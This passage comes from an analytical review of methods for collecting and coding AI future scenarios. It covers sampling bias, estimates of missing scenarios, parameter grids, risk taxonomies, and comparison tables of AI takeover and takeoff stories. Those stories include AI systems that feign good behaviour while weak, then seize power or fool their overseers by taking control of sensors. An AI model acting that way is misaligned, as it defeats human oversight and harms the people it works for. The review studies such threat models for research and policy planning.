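Even a careful search finds only what people chose to write and publish, and they probably favour dramatic stories. Avin argues that fiction writers have to entertain to earn a living, that extremes appeal to audiences and that attention goes mostly to a few popular works. Policy teams have other reasons to prefer striking futures. CFG chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought, and the Government Office for Science wanted its set to stretch policymakers' assumptions.

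This argument has limits, because all four institutional sets in the table above include a quiet future in which AI progress slows or stalls. The appliedAI Institute considers its quiet future only 5% likely, yet that scenario makes up a third of its set. Sets that aim for contrast may therefore overrepresent quiet futures relative to what their authors expect, even if novels and films underrepresent them. Reporting results separately for each kind of writing is safer than applying one correction to the whole corpus.

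Language is a more obvious source of bias. Lauer's and Barnett's teams both collected only English-language work, so neither can show how much exists in other languages. Barnett and colleagues rejected only one paper for its language at the full-text stage, but they had used English phrases to search a largely English-language library. Avin admits that the survey's examples reflect the author's region, language and discipline.

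Work from elsewhere may also concern subjects other than AI. Twelve of the papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed aimed mainly to help marginalised groups imagine technological futures, and only one of these focused on AI. One project explored green energy with the ovaHimba people of Namibia and Angola, and another explored responses to illiteracy with Imazighen communities in Morocco. A search for "artificial intelligence" could miss both. Mische's *Ensemble Interventions* examines a database of 240 public-interest scenario projects worldwide since the 1990s and describes unequal access to resources, expertise and political influence. The projects cover subjects such as democracy, migration and food, so they are only indirect evidence about AI, but the database shows that a worldwide collection is feasible. To build one for AI, a team would need native speakers to choose the search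 terms and suggest places to look.

The same people also appear in several projects. Mische found this across public-interest scenario work, and CFG's study shows it in detail for AI. The experts who commented on CFG's drafts included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both co-wrote *AI 2027*. CFG also used a story Kokotajlo published in 2021 to help choose what to track in its scenarios. CFG's team met regularly with other researchers through Convergence Analysis' AI Scenarios Network to share ideas and criticise each other's scenarios.

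Kokotajlo also commented on RAND's review. Another of CFG's experts, Matthew da Mota, is named in *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report by the Canadian think tank CIGI on a workshop it held with Canada's Privy Council Office in March 2025. RAND's review cites what it calls an independent European assessment as support for AGI arriving between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. But RAND published that assessment too, and Bengüsu Özcan, who co-wrote it, worked on CFG's scenarios.

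None of this is improper, and outside advice can make a set more varied. CFG at first assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, but after feedback it added an ending in which rival powers avoid direct conflict but remain divided. Still, ten scenarios that all place AGI before 2035 are weaker evidence if their writers advised one another than if they worked separately. RAND's review similarly warns that shared social networks and incentives can lead forecasters to make the same errors. A team can record who advised whom, treat closely linked documents as a cluster and check whether its findings hold when each cluster counts only once.

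### Estimating how many scenarios are missing

Checking how much two separately compiled lists of scenarios overlap gives a rough estimate of how many the search has missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They mark one catch, release it and count the marked fish in the next.

Suppose one researcher finds 40 scenarios, another finds 30, and 15 are on both lists. The first researcher has found half of the second's list. If the second list is a fair sample of everything that exists, the first researcher has probably found about half of that too, so the total is about 80:

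40 × 30 / 15 = 80

Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 15 = 55 different scenarios, so about 25 of the estimated 80 are missing. Because the overlap is so small, chance error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 60 to 100.

If the missing 25 scenarios resemble the rest, a cell with only one scenario has a 31% chance of looking empty, and a cell with two has a chance of just under 10%. So an apparent gap could easily contain a single scenario that nobody found.

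The method assumes that being on one list does not make a scenario more likely to be on the other. Copying breaks this assumption and makes the estimate too low. For example, the second researcher might have found 25 scenarios independently, 10 of them also on the first list, and then copied five more from that list. The independent finds give an estimate of 40 × 25 / 10 = 100, but the finished lists still give 40 × 30 / 15 = 80. If the true total is 100, 45 scenarios are missing from both lists, but the estimate of 80 implies that only 25 are.

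Differences in fame have the same effect even without any copying, because both researchers will find *AI 2027* and neither may find an obscure workshop report in Korean. Since AI scenario writers read one another's work, the estimate should usually be treated as a minimum. But it can also be too high. If one researcher searches only government sites and the other only forums, their lists will hardly overlap, however complete each one is. The overlap also shrinks if the researchers don't notice that two titles belong to the same scenario. Missing three such matches raises the estimate from 80 to 100.

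### Counting scenarios once or by influence

Once the corpus is complete, the team has to decide how to weight the scenarios. As with the environmental scenarios, counting each one once is suited to finding gaps, while weighting them by influence shows which futures shape debate and policy.

For example, if a corpus has one fast-takeoff scenario with 60 citations and four slow-takeoff scenarios with 10 each, fast takeoff makes up 20% of the scenarios but 60% of the citations. The same cells are occupied whether scenarios are counted equally or weighted by citations.

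Influence is also hard to measure for AI scenarios. Citations favour older and academic work, and page views are rarely public. Use by governments may matter more than either, but records of it are uneven. The OECD reports that its scenarios contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its first set widely. Neither statement includes a number that a team could use as a weight. A team could instead mark the scenarios that governments are known to have used and describe that group separately.

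Counting each scenario once also implicitly gives more weight to documents with more endings. In the table of five documents, CFG supplies 28% of the main scenarios, but up to 34% if endings, variations and visions are counted separately. Giving each document a total weight of one, shared among its scenarios, would reduce CFG's share to 20%.

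## Tables that already compare AI takeover and takeoff stories

In 2021, two AI safety researchers compared seven prominent stories of AI takeover. They defined a takeover as an outcome in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. They picked the stories by hand and wanted to explain how they differ, not to find missing ones. They invited corrections because they were interpreting other people's work, and Joe Carlsmith, whose report on power-seeking AI they had cited, corrected them.

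### Seven takeover stories on three variables

- *Brain in a box*, the classic story from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: a single system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and takes control.
- *Flash economy*, by Andrew Critch: several systems become superintelligent within months, divide the Earth between them and run whole industries until they have used up what humans need to survive.
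- *What failure looks like, part 1*, by Paul Christiano: society hands more and more work to AI systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and human goals slowly lose influence.
- *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, also by Christiano: AI systems try to make the world look good to human judges, and eventually find it easier to seize the sensors than to improve the world.
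- *Production web*, by Critch: automated companies maximise output and gradually consume resources such as drinking water.
- *What failure looks like, part 2*, by Christiano: AI systems acquire goals of their own, behave well while they are weak, and take over during a crisis such as a war.
- *Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage*, by Daniel Kokotajlo: AI spreads through the economy without a sudden jump, but one system buys more computing hardware, pulls ahead and defeats all its rivals.

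The researchers coded each story on speed, polarity and type of misalignment. *Brain in a box* has two rows, one for its outer-misaligned version and one for its inner-misaligned version.

| Story | Speed | Polarity | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brain in a box*, outer version | fast | unipolar | outer |
| *Brain in a box*, inner version | fast | unipolar | inner |
| *Flash economy* | fast | multipolar | outer |
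| *What failure looks like, part 1* | slow | multipolar | outer |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | slow | multipolar | outer |
| *Production web* | slow | multipolar | outer |
| *What failure looks like, part 2* | slow | multipolar | inner |
| *Soft takeoff* | slow | unipolar | outer or inner |

A story counts as fast here if capability jumps suddenly and slow otherwise, so Kokotajlo's story counts as slow even though AI in it advances much faster than it does today. None of the stories combines a fast takeoff with multipolarity and inner misalignment.

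### What a shared profile hides

Three of the stories have the same profile (slow, multipolar and outer-misaligned), although the researchers described the three variables as sufficient to tell the stories apart. In the text, the researchers separate these three by how badly the training objective misses what people want. They compare an objective to a window through which the system sees the world. The less the window shows, the more harm the system can do without lowering its score.

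In *What failure looks like, part 1*, the systems have to keep the world looking good on many measures, and the researchers think they are about as likely as not to leave some humans alone. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, there are fewer measures, so the systems can fool their overseers more easily and are less likely to spare anyone. In *Production web*, the objective is output regardless of human approval, so extinction is the only likely outcome. With each story, the point of no return comes earlier, and small accidents that could serve as warnings become more likely or more severe. All three stories are coded "outer", so a regulator couldn't use that code to judge how many warnings to expect.

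The researchers name six more variables:

- agency, or how far the systems pursue large goals through long-term plans
- generality, or how wide a range of tasks they can do
- competitive pressure to deploy them despite the danger
- how and when the takeover becomes irreversible
- how similar the AI systems are to one another
- whether the systems cooperate or fight

All seven stories are about highly agentic, generally capable systems, so agency and generality cannot help to distinguish them. A variable with only one value in the corpus can still point to a gap, however. The researchers considered takeover by non-agentic AI implausible, but they thought narrow AI with goals of its own was neglected and asked for more stories about it.

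A follow-up comparison added four characteristics: the human decisions each takeover depends on, competitive pressure, the abilities the AI needs to take over, and how well short-term fixes work on misaligned systems. Codes can easily shift between comparisons, even when the same people wrote both. The first comparison suggests that *Another (outer) alignment failure story* needs somewhat stronger competitive pressure than *What failure looks like, part 1*, or faster progress, to explain why people ignore more visible accidents. The follow-up codes its competitive pressure as weaker, because society in that story works harder to correct mistakes. Both readings are reasonable, since the first is about what would make the plot believable and the second is about how people in the story behave.

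The follow-up also changed some of the values to create four new stories. One fills the gap for narrow AI by having a system with a single powerful skill, such as manipulating people, take over without being much more capable than its rivals. In another, *Automated War*, military AI systems pursue their operators' goals well at first but misjudge one another and fight ruinous wars, a failure that neither "outer" nor "inner" describes well.

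A third, *Compounding Disasters*, starts from the assumption that short-term fixes hardly work. In the finished story, though, they might work easily, with nobody trying them because early accidents have done so much damage. A story written to fill a cell may not fit that cell once it is finished, so coders should work from the finished text rather than the author's plan.

### Five views of takeoff on four questions

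*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, an undated page on Issa Rice's wiki, compares views of how AI might move past human level. It asks four questions about each:

1. Does the world change significantly before AI reaches a critical level of capability?
2. Is there an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate?
3. Is there a discontinuity, in which one project suddenly has much more advanced AI than everyone else combined?
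4. Can a single project gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world?

The question marks in the table are Rice's.

| View | Earlier changes | Intelligence explosion | Discontinuity | Decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, hard takeoff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Christiano, slow takeoff | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
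| Robin Hanson, slow takeoff | Yes | No? | No | No |
| Eric Drexler, comprehensive AI services | Yes | No? | No | No? |

The notes explain most of the difficult entries. Christiano gets a "Yes" for the intelligence explosion because he considers one very likely, even though his takeoff is "slow". Hanson gets a "No?" because he questions how fast one system could grow relative to everything else, though he accepts that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's. Rice finds this close to Christiano's view and is unsure how the two differ. Changing Hanson's "No?" to "Yes" would make his row identical to Christiano's. Drexler gets a "No?" because he pictures many AI services improving one another, with no single agent improving itself.

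Two of the three question marks are in the same column, which suggests that its question is unclear. It does not specify whether a single system has to improve itself or whether improvement across the AI economy as a whole also counts. Marking doubtful codes, which most published tables do not do, is good practice because it shows readers which ones to check first.

The columns for earlier changes and discontinuity have opposite values in all five rows, so one of them is redundant for this set. Rice also doubts that a project could hold a decisive advantage for long without a discontinuity, because it could probably use its power to pull far ahead in AI as well. Only Kokotajlo's row has a decisive advantage without a discontinuity, which matches his soft-takeoff story. Rice suggests asking whether anyone gains a decisive advantage and, if so, whether a discontinuity produced it.

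Each row represents a person's view, which may cover several scenarios. According to a note, Kokotajlo's row needs splitting for this reason. Rice also mentions two other possible measures, time in days or years and departures from the trend in economic growth, but doubts that the real disagreement lies there. That may justify leaving them out of a table about disagreements, but someone looking for gaps would still need them, because authors don't disagree about a period they all overlook.

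### A map without a stated method

Globaia charts its 26 outcomes with human control on the horizontal axis and human wellbeing on the vertical. According to the page, the clustering shows that most scenarios involve surrendering control.

The page does not define a corpus, give a rule for placing the dots or name anyone who coded them. Its source notes cover only the estimates of catastrophe risk further down. The clustering therefore shows which futures Globaia chose to include and where it placed them. It is weak evidence of how often people who write about AI expect humans to lose control.

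The word "most" also depends on what Globaia counts. Its summary refers to 34 futures: the 26 outcomes plus eight routes to an AI takeover, in which humans lose control by definition. A majority of 34 is 18, so the claim would hold even if only 10 of the 26 outcomes involved surrendering control, whereas a majority of the 26 alone would take 14. Since control is a continuous scale, Globaia would also need to state the point at which humans count as having surrendered it.

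A second chart orders 17 takeoff scenarios from safest to most dangerous, starting with a transition over decades and ending with a leap within days. The order is based on the assumption that faster takeoff is more dangerous, so the chart is not evidence for that claim.

Stories that end well are harder to put in a table. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026) groups them into five clusters, such as futures in which abundance makes cooperation attractive and futures in which humanity strikes a bargain with its AI successors. The clusters overlap, so they cannot serve as the values of a single variable. The survey also finds that positive visions tend to lack "a theory of transition", meaning that they describe a future but not how the world gets there. A coder would therefore often have to leave takeoff speed blank.

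### Attempts to code a wider literature

AI research still seems to lack a systematic collection of scenarios coded to show which combinations of variables are missing. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) comes closest in size. The team, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They counted a passage as a scenario if it explained in detail, as a story or an argument, how an AI system could cause a particular outcome, and if it fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Forty scenarios met both criteria.

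The team then kept only the scenarios with outcomes specific enough to estimate their economic cost, which left 12. Four end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in failures of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a large war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

Stix and colleagues plotted the 12 scenarios by severity (how many people the event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). The scenarios rarely contained enough detail to estimate the cost of persistence separately, so the team used the same dollar figure for both axes. As a result, every scenario lies on the diagonal and the rest of the chart is empty. A severe but brief disaster would be misplaced on this chart, as would a mild one that nobody can stop.

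The gap at the low end of the diagonal is more informative. None of the 12 scenarios falls below about $1.4 billion, a threshold the team adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. Eight lie between that threshold and an existential catastrophe, and the other four are the extinction scenarios. The team infers that "loss of control" refers to events larger than any that AI has caused so far. But the team chose works about the implications of future AI progress, which are unlikely to dwell on small failures. One of its examples of a minor failure, a coding system that deleted a company's database, came from a news report instead.

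Requiring a cost estimate also affected which endings remained. The team acknowledges that extinction is unusually easy to price, and it gave all four extinction scenarios the same figure, $543.5 trillion. Two of them, by Leonard Dung and Joe Carlsmith, come from arguments about humanity permanently losing power, with extinction as one way that could happen. The team excluded disempowerment itself because it is so uncertain. *What failure looks like, part 1*, in which people may survive but no longer shape the future, would be hard to place on this chart.

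The coding of *Production web* depends on what counts as one scenario. The 2021 comparison treats it as a single story with extinction as the only likely ending. The Apollo team took two scenarios from a 2023 paper by Critch and Stuart Russell. In one, people shut the production web down and suffer decades of economic hardship, while in the other humanity goes extinct.

A smaller review from 2022 does report empty cells. Safety researchers at a large AI company sorted ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe by two variables, the technical source of the misalignment and the path from there to catastrophe. The source could be flawed feedback during training (roughly, outer misalignment), a goal that generalises badly to new situations (roughly, inner misalignment), or both.

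| Path to catastrophe | Flawed feedback | Both | Badly generalised goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system seeks power | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Many systems interact harmfully | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers called the two zeros potential gaps and suggested that somebody fill them. They also admitted they had not studied the interaction of many systems in much depth and had concentrated on the most popular writings. Ten popular accounts are too few to show that nobody has written about a combination.

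Their definitions may also have helped create the gaps. They coded an account as "flawed feedback" if even one piece of feedback in a huge training set was bad, so only an account with perfect training feedback could go in the right-hand column. The lower row required the danger to come from the interaction between systems, not merely from the presence of many systems. They therefore put *What failure looks like, part 2* in the upper row, under "both", although its takeover involves a cascade of failures across many systems. A coder who gave more weight to the cascade would move it to the lower row and fill one of the gaps.

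The opposite approach is to choose the cells first and then find a scenario for each. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test which government capabilities would be useful across many AI crises. The team took four classes of threat (loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI) and divided each by three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the harm is intended. This gives eight combinations per class and 32 in all. When several scenarios fitted a combination, the team preferred the more severe ones.

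They filled every cell to avoid a known problem with hand-picked sets of scenarios, which can over-represent one kind of event. Twelve of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for emergency planning concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Filling the grid avoids that problem on the chosen axes, but it cannot show which futures other authors have neglected, because every cell is filled.

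It doesn't remove imbalances on other variables either. Mengesha and colleagues compared their scenarios with the UK government's five futures for 2030. They found that each scenario could occur in at least two of the futures, but most fitted the rapid progress of the *Take-Off* future better than the *Slow Burn* future.

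## Parameter grids and risk taxonomies as coding schemes

A team coding a corpus of AI scenarios can borrow existing variables instead of inventing its own. Several groups have already broken the future of AI down into variables and values, usually to generate their own scenarios, and others have sorted AI risks into categories. Both kinds of scheme resemble codebooks, though few of their makers intended them for describing other people's scenarios.

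### From a list of variables to a grid

Most of the schemes for generating scenarios come from morphological analysis, a method for problems with many dimensions that are hard to put into numbers. It has five steps:

1. Choose the variables that matter most.
2. Give each variable a short list of values, so that any future has exactly one value on each variable.
3. Form every combination of one value per variable.
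4. Compare the values two at a time and mark the pairs that could not occur together. Practitioners call this cross-consistency assessment.
5. Delete every combination that contains a marked pair, and write scenarios from some of the rest.

Comparing pairs saves work only when the grid is large enough. The five variables used for *Sprint* and *Handover* form 40 pairs but only 32 combinations. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) gives the example of four variables with four values each, which form 256 combinations but only 96 pairs.

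Each marked pair also removes a large part of the grid. If an analyst decides that a fast takeoff and strong governance cannot occur together, 8 of the 32 combinations disappear, including *Sprint* with a treaty in force.

A coder needs only the first two steps, because the texts supply the combinations. Unlike someone generating scenarios, though, a coder can't set every variable and has to work with what the author wrote, so a coding scheme needs values such as "silent" and "none of these". None of the three grids discussed here has them.

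The grid by Kilian and colleagues, from the US National Intelligence University, is the largest of the three. It has 14 variables, which they call dimensions, grouped into three classes.

| Class | Dimension | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Technological transitions | Capability | low; moderate; ecology of interacting systems; AGI |
| | Transition | slow; moderate uncontrolled; moderate competitive; fast |
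| | Diffusion | decentralised; multipolar; centralised |
| | Timeline | under 20 years; 20–40 years; over 40 years |
| | Accelerant | better use of existing computing power; new insight; embodiment or new data |
| | Paradigm | current; new; hybrid |
| Socio-technical ecology | Race dynamics | cooperation; isolation; monopolisation; arms race |
| | Dominant risk | misuse; failures; structural |
| | Technical safety risk | goal alignment; power-seeking; inner alignment |
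| Control | Safety techniques | current ones scale up; new ones needed; custom ones for each system |
| | Actor | coalition of states; country; institution; individual |
| | Region | US and Western Europe; Asia-Pacific; Africa or Latin America |
| | International governance | weak; moderate; strong |
| | Corporate governance | decreasing; moderate; strengthening |

Four dimensions have four values and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. Kilian and colleagues report the same total but count 47 values. There are 46 (4 × 4 + 10 × 3), as listed in both their appendix and their table of ratings. The miscount does not affect the number of combinations.

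### Rating the values

Kilian and colleagues asked AI researchers, risk analysts and members of AI safety forums to rate each value separately. They received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact, which many respondents found harder to judge.

On a scale up to 100, respondents gave the highest likelihood ratings to the first advanced system coming from the US, Western Europe or their close allies (78), goal alignment remaining the main technical problem (74) and failures of AI systems being the dominant risk (74). They gave the highest impact ratings to a fast takeoff (88), an arms race (86) and power-seeking AI (84). They thought a fast takeoff was less likely (45) than either kind of moderate takeoff (55 each). They rated the likelihood of advanced AI arriving in 20 to 40 years at 66, compared with 42 for sooner and 43 for later. These three ratings add up to 151, so they cannot be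 probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes.

The team scored each pair of values by averaging the two values' ratings. For example, AGI (51) with a moderate competitive takeoff (55) gets a likelihood of 53. A true probability could be at most 51, because two things cannot be more likely to happen together than the less likely one is to happen at all.

Averaging also ignores whether the values fit together. "Low" capability means AI stays about as capable as it was in 2022, and a "fast" transition means a leap to superintelligence within days. This contradictory pair scores 36, while the consistent pair of low capability and a slow transition scores 30.

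The consistency check should have removed such contradictions, but Kilian and colleagues give only one example of an inconsistent pair, a value paired with itself. They kept 1,120 pairs for the final step, but 46 values form only 1,035 different pairs, so some must have been included more than once. It is unclear how many contradictions the check removed.

An algorithm then sorted the pairs into four clusters with similar scores, and the team wrote a future for each:

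- *Balancing Act*: countries turn inward, AI remains weak, misuse is the main risk, and advanced AI arrives only after about 2062.
- *Accelerating Change*: a few giant companies dominate, and technology outruns the institutions meant to manage it. Advanced AI arrives between about 2042 and 2062.
- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*: in the same period, many modest AI systems that communicate with one another develop general abilities.
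- *Emergence*: during an arms race, a closed programme in Asia produces a fast takeoff before 2042, and the AI seeks power.

Clustering by score can combine values that an author would not have put together. In *Accelerating Change*, for example, governance and safety standards improve despite the tense geopolitical setting. Kilian and colleagues note that similar scenarios rarely include some of these values, but they give no count.

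The correlations between ratings are more useful for finding gaps. A fast takeoff, an arms race, weak governance and a timeline under 20 years fell in one group. Cooperation, strong governance and a timeline over 40 years fell in another. These groups show only which ratings moved together, so combinations that cross them may still be possible. If scenario writers make the same associations, those combinations, such as a fast takeoff under strong governance, are a good place to look for gaps.

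### Choosing the variables

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) narrowed 25 candidate parameters (its methodology page lists only 22) to nine using two criteria. The first was decision relevance, meaning that a change in the parameter could alter major choices, such as where billions in AI investment go or what an international agreement contains. The second was causal independence, so CFG dropped parameters that mainly acted through others ("upstream") or mainly resulted from them ("downstream").

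| Parameter | Counts as "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably carry out well-defined cognitive tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs, and roughly match humans on all relevant tests of agency |
| Automated AI research and development (R&D) | AI agents can make the whole process at least three times faster, whether or not anyone uses them for it |
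| Guardrails against misuse | safeguards in closed frontier models and biological design tools prevent misuse that causes over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in damage or changes of over 3% in election outcomes |
| Scalable alignment | a known method robustly gives AI systems their developer's goals, even where humans can no longer give accurate feedback |
| Narrow US lead over China | the leading US developer is less than one year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
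| Clear front-runner | one developer is at least one year ahead of all competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | both governments have launched big projects, such as investments of over $10 billion, to beat the other to a decisive advantage |
| Multilateral AI safety agreement | at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding framework that restricts the development of models above a set threshold |

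The second criterion removed two parameters that are central to many other scenarios. One was a discontinuous takeoff, in which a developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. CFG dropped it because its main effect is to make misalignment more likely. The other was a decisive strategic advantage, which CFG considered a likely result of superintelligence.

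These cuts help a team avoid writing nearly the same scenario twice. In a codebook, however, they would build one theory of AI into the variables. An author might describe a sudden takeoff that goes well, or a superintelligence that cannot dominate anyone. Researchers looking for gaps should be able to recognise such scenarios as unusual, but none of the nine parameters records what makes them so.

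The Government Office for Science chose fewer and broader variables. Its first set had five: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. The 2026 update added a sixth, labour displacement, which separates AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI, which the office now calls "adoption". The office also moved constraints, such as shortages of computing power, into "capability", and renamed "safety" as "security".

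Splitting one variable into two enlarges the grid even if the scenarios stay the same. With two extremes per variable, going from five variables to six doubles the number of combinations from 32 to 64. Five scenarios in different cells would then cover 8% of the grid instead of 16%.

Several of the remaining variables could be split too. "Security" covers both whether AI acts as intended and how well malicious actors can exploit it, so a future with well-aligned AI and rampant cybercrime has no obvious score. "Distribution and model access" combines the concentration of AI development, the price of AI and the gap between open and closed models, so a low score doesn't indicate polarity, as *Take-Off* showed.

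### Turning variables into values

CFG's thresholds are a strength, because two readers can check whether a story meets them. But stories often lack the details needed to apply them. In *Handover*, a treaty among "the main AI powers" limits the largest training runs, but a coder can't tell whether 20 countries have signed it. Few authors state how many computing operations went into a model or how far an election result shifted.

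A precise threshold can also go out of date. CFG estimates that the largest training run of 2024 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Even at the slowest growth rate in its scenarios, a factor of 2.5 a year, the largest run of 2025 would have passed 10²⁷, so models above that threshold may soon be ordinary.

Even a precise definition can be misapplied. When CFG explains why it ruled out one combination, it describes the "narrow" US lead as at least a year, the opposite of its own definition. It is also unclear from the definition which value to enter if China is ahead.

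Another weakness of yes-or-no parameters is that "no" can mean either that something did not happen or that the author never mentioned it. CFG largely avoided this in its own scenarios. For instance, where it expected no powerful open-weight models, it explained why. Other authors had no reason to do so. The parameters also have no dates, so a treaty signed in 2028 and one signed in 2045 get the same code.

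The UK team used scales from 1 to 5. *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* (2025), from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), gives the scores for the first set of scenarios. The last column shows what happened to each scenario in the update.

| First set | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation | In the 2026 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unpredictable Advanced AI* | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | merged into *Take-Off* |
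| *AI Disrupts the Workforce* | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | *Transformation Economy* |
| *AI "Wild West"* | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | *Open Frontier* |
| *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge* | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | *Take-Off* |
| *AI Disappoints* | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | *Slow Burn* |

The first set deliberately left out largely benign futures because most of the experts consulted thought good outcomes would require government action. The update added *Augmented Growth*, in which AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, humans stay involved in most work, and allied countries agree on safety standards.

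The merger of two scenarios into *Take-Off* had the opposite effect. *Knife's Edge* had paired the highest capability score with a safety score of 4, and the update lowered the safety score to 1. As a result, AI is unsafe in the only 2026 scenario where it outperforms experts at virtually everything. The office had good reasons for the change, including the overlap between the two older scenarios.

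Scores from the two sets are hard to compare because the ends of each scale are relative to what seemed plausible at the time. In the 2026 set, a capability score of 1 still means systems substantially better than those of 2026. Scores can also vary within one document. The Government Office for Science gives *Slow Burn* a 2 for access in its comparison with the first set and a 3 in the scenario itself.

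Kilian's values have a different problem. Some overlap, and others leave durations uncovered. Advanced AI before 2040 counts as "under 20 years", but "20–40 years" starts in 2035, so a scenario set in 2037 fits both. A "fast" transition takes minutes, hours or days, both "moderate" values cover months to just under a decade, and a "slow" transition takes decades or longer. *Sprint*, where the transition takes weeks, therefore falls between "fast" and "moderate", and *Handover*, where it takes fifteen years, falls between "moderate" and "slow".

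The scheme also has no way to code a future in which people have solved alignment. When misuse is the dominant risk, alignment is by definition "under control", but the coder must still choose a value for technical safety risk, and all three values describe an unsolved problem.

### Sorting outcomes and risks

A scheme can also sort whole futures by how they end. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023), a translation of work first presented in Japanese in 2018, distinguishes four outcomes. In the "singleton" outcome, one superintelligence gains a decisive advantage. In the "multipolar" outcome, this remains technically possible, but treaties, politics or rivalry between AI systems prevent it. In the "ecosystem" outcome, AI stops improving before any system can dominate, and many interdependent systems become impossible to switch off. In the "upper-bound"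 outcome, AI never reaches human level.

In Takahashi's analysis, six constraints determine which outcome occurs: limits on AI's autonomy, its ability to improve its own design, the energy efficiency of computing, the renewal of hardware, the advantage one system can gain over others, and how fast a system spread over long distances can respond. Coded as yes-or-no variables, these would form 64 combinations. Takahashi instead arranges them as branch points in a tree with four endings, which is easier to survey but hides differences between futures that share an ending.

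The line between "multipolar" and "ecosystem" is difficult to code because it depends on what could have happened. In *Handover*, no system dominates, but it is unclear from the story whether the treaty or some technical limit is responsible. Takahashi accepts that a multipolar world could count as an ecosystem of superintelligences. The four outcomes also don't cover whether people are better or worse off.

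Risk taxonomies are far more numerous. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks, run mainly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). These totals match Version 4, which came out in December 2025 with nine new frameworks and about 200 new categories of risk, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). Version 4 still seems to be the latest, since the project's home page, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, listed 74 frameworks in June 2026.

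Slattery and colleagues extracted each risk as its source presented it, then coded it using two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the result was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment, with "other" as an option for each. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by type of harm into 7 domains and 24 subdomains, from unfair discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. One person coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. The team has not tested whether outsiders would assign the same codes.

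Their method of building categories would suit a scenario codebook. They based the causal taxonomy on a 2016 scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, which classifies AIs by both when they become dangerous and the cause (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment or independently). They coded a sample of risks, changed the categories where risks did not fit, and repeated this until the scheme was stable.

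The database also shows that individual frameworks cover only 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range of 1 to 20. Only 3% include the welfare and rights of AI systems, and only 7% include risks from interactions between several AI systems. The 7% figure may be somewhat too low because each risk was assigned only to its best-fitting subdomain. A risk involving both a race between developers and a clash between their systems could therefore have been placed under "competitive dynamics".

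Smaller taxonomies ask other questions:

- Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, code failures by consequences, human intent, preventability and stage of development. One failure can have several codes.
- Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's 2023 taxonomy asks whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were united and whether they acted deliberately.
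- Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger sort catastrophes by how powerful AI has become when they occur.
- A 2025 framework by Chin, which the MIT AI Risk Repository summarises, describes catastrophic risks by seven attributes, including intent and polarity.
- Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates decisive risks, in which a sudden event overwhelms humanity, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until it collapses.

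Kasirzadeh's distinction is the closest to a variable that describes a whole scenario. It records how quickly harm builds up, which can differ from how quickly AI improves.

The table compares the main schemes as codebooks for other people's stories.

| Scheme | Unit coded | Variables | Do values exclude one another? | Room for good outcomes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues | whole future | 14, with 3 or 4 values | not always; timelines overlap | cooperation and strong governance, but no solved alignment | three periods |
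| Centre for Future Generations | whole future | 9, yes or no | yes | solved alignment, guardrails and a treaty | no dates |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | the world in 2030 | 6, scored 1 to 5 | yes, but one score can cover several questions | high security and cooperation | fixed at 2030 |
| Takahashi | long-term outcome | 1 with four values, plus 6 branch points | mostly; "multipolar" can count as "ecosystem" | none recorded | order of branch points, no dates |
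| Slattery and colleagues | single risk | 3 causal, plus 24 subdomains | causal values do; subdomains overlap | none | before or after deployment |
| Scott and Yampolskiy | single failure | 4 | no; several codes allowed | almost none | stage of development |

### Why a list of hazards cannot describe a whole future

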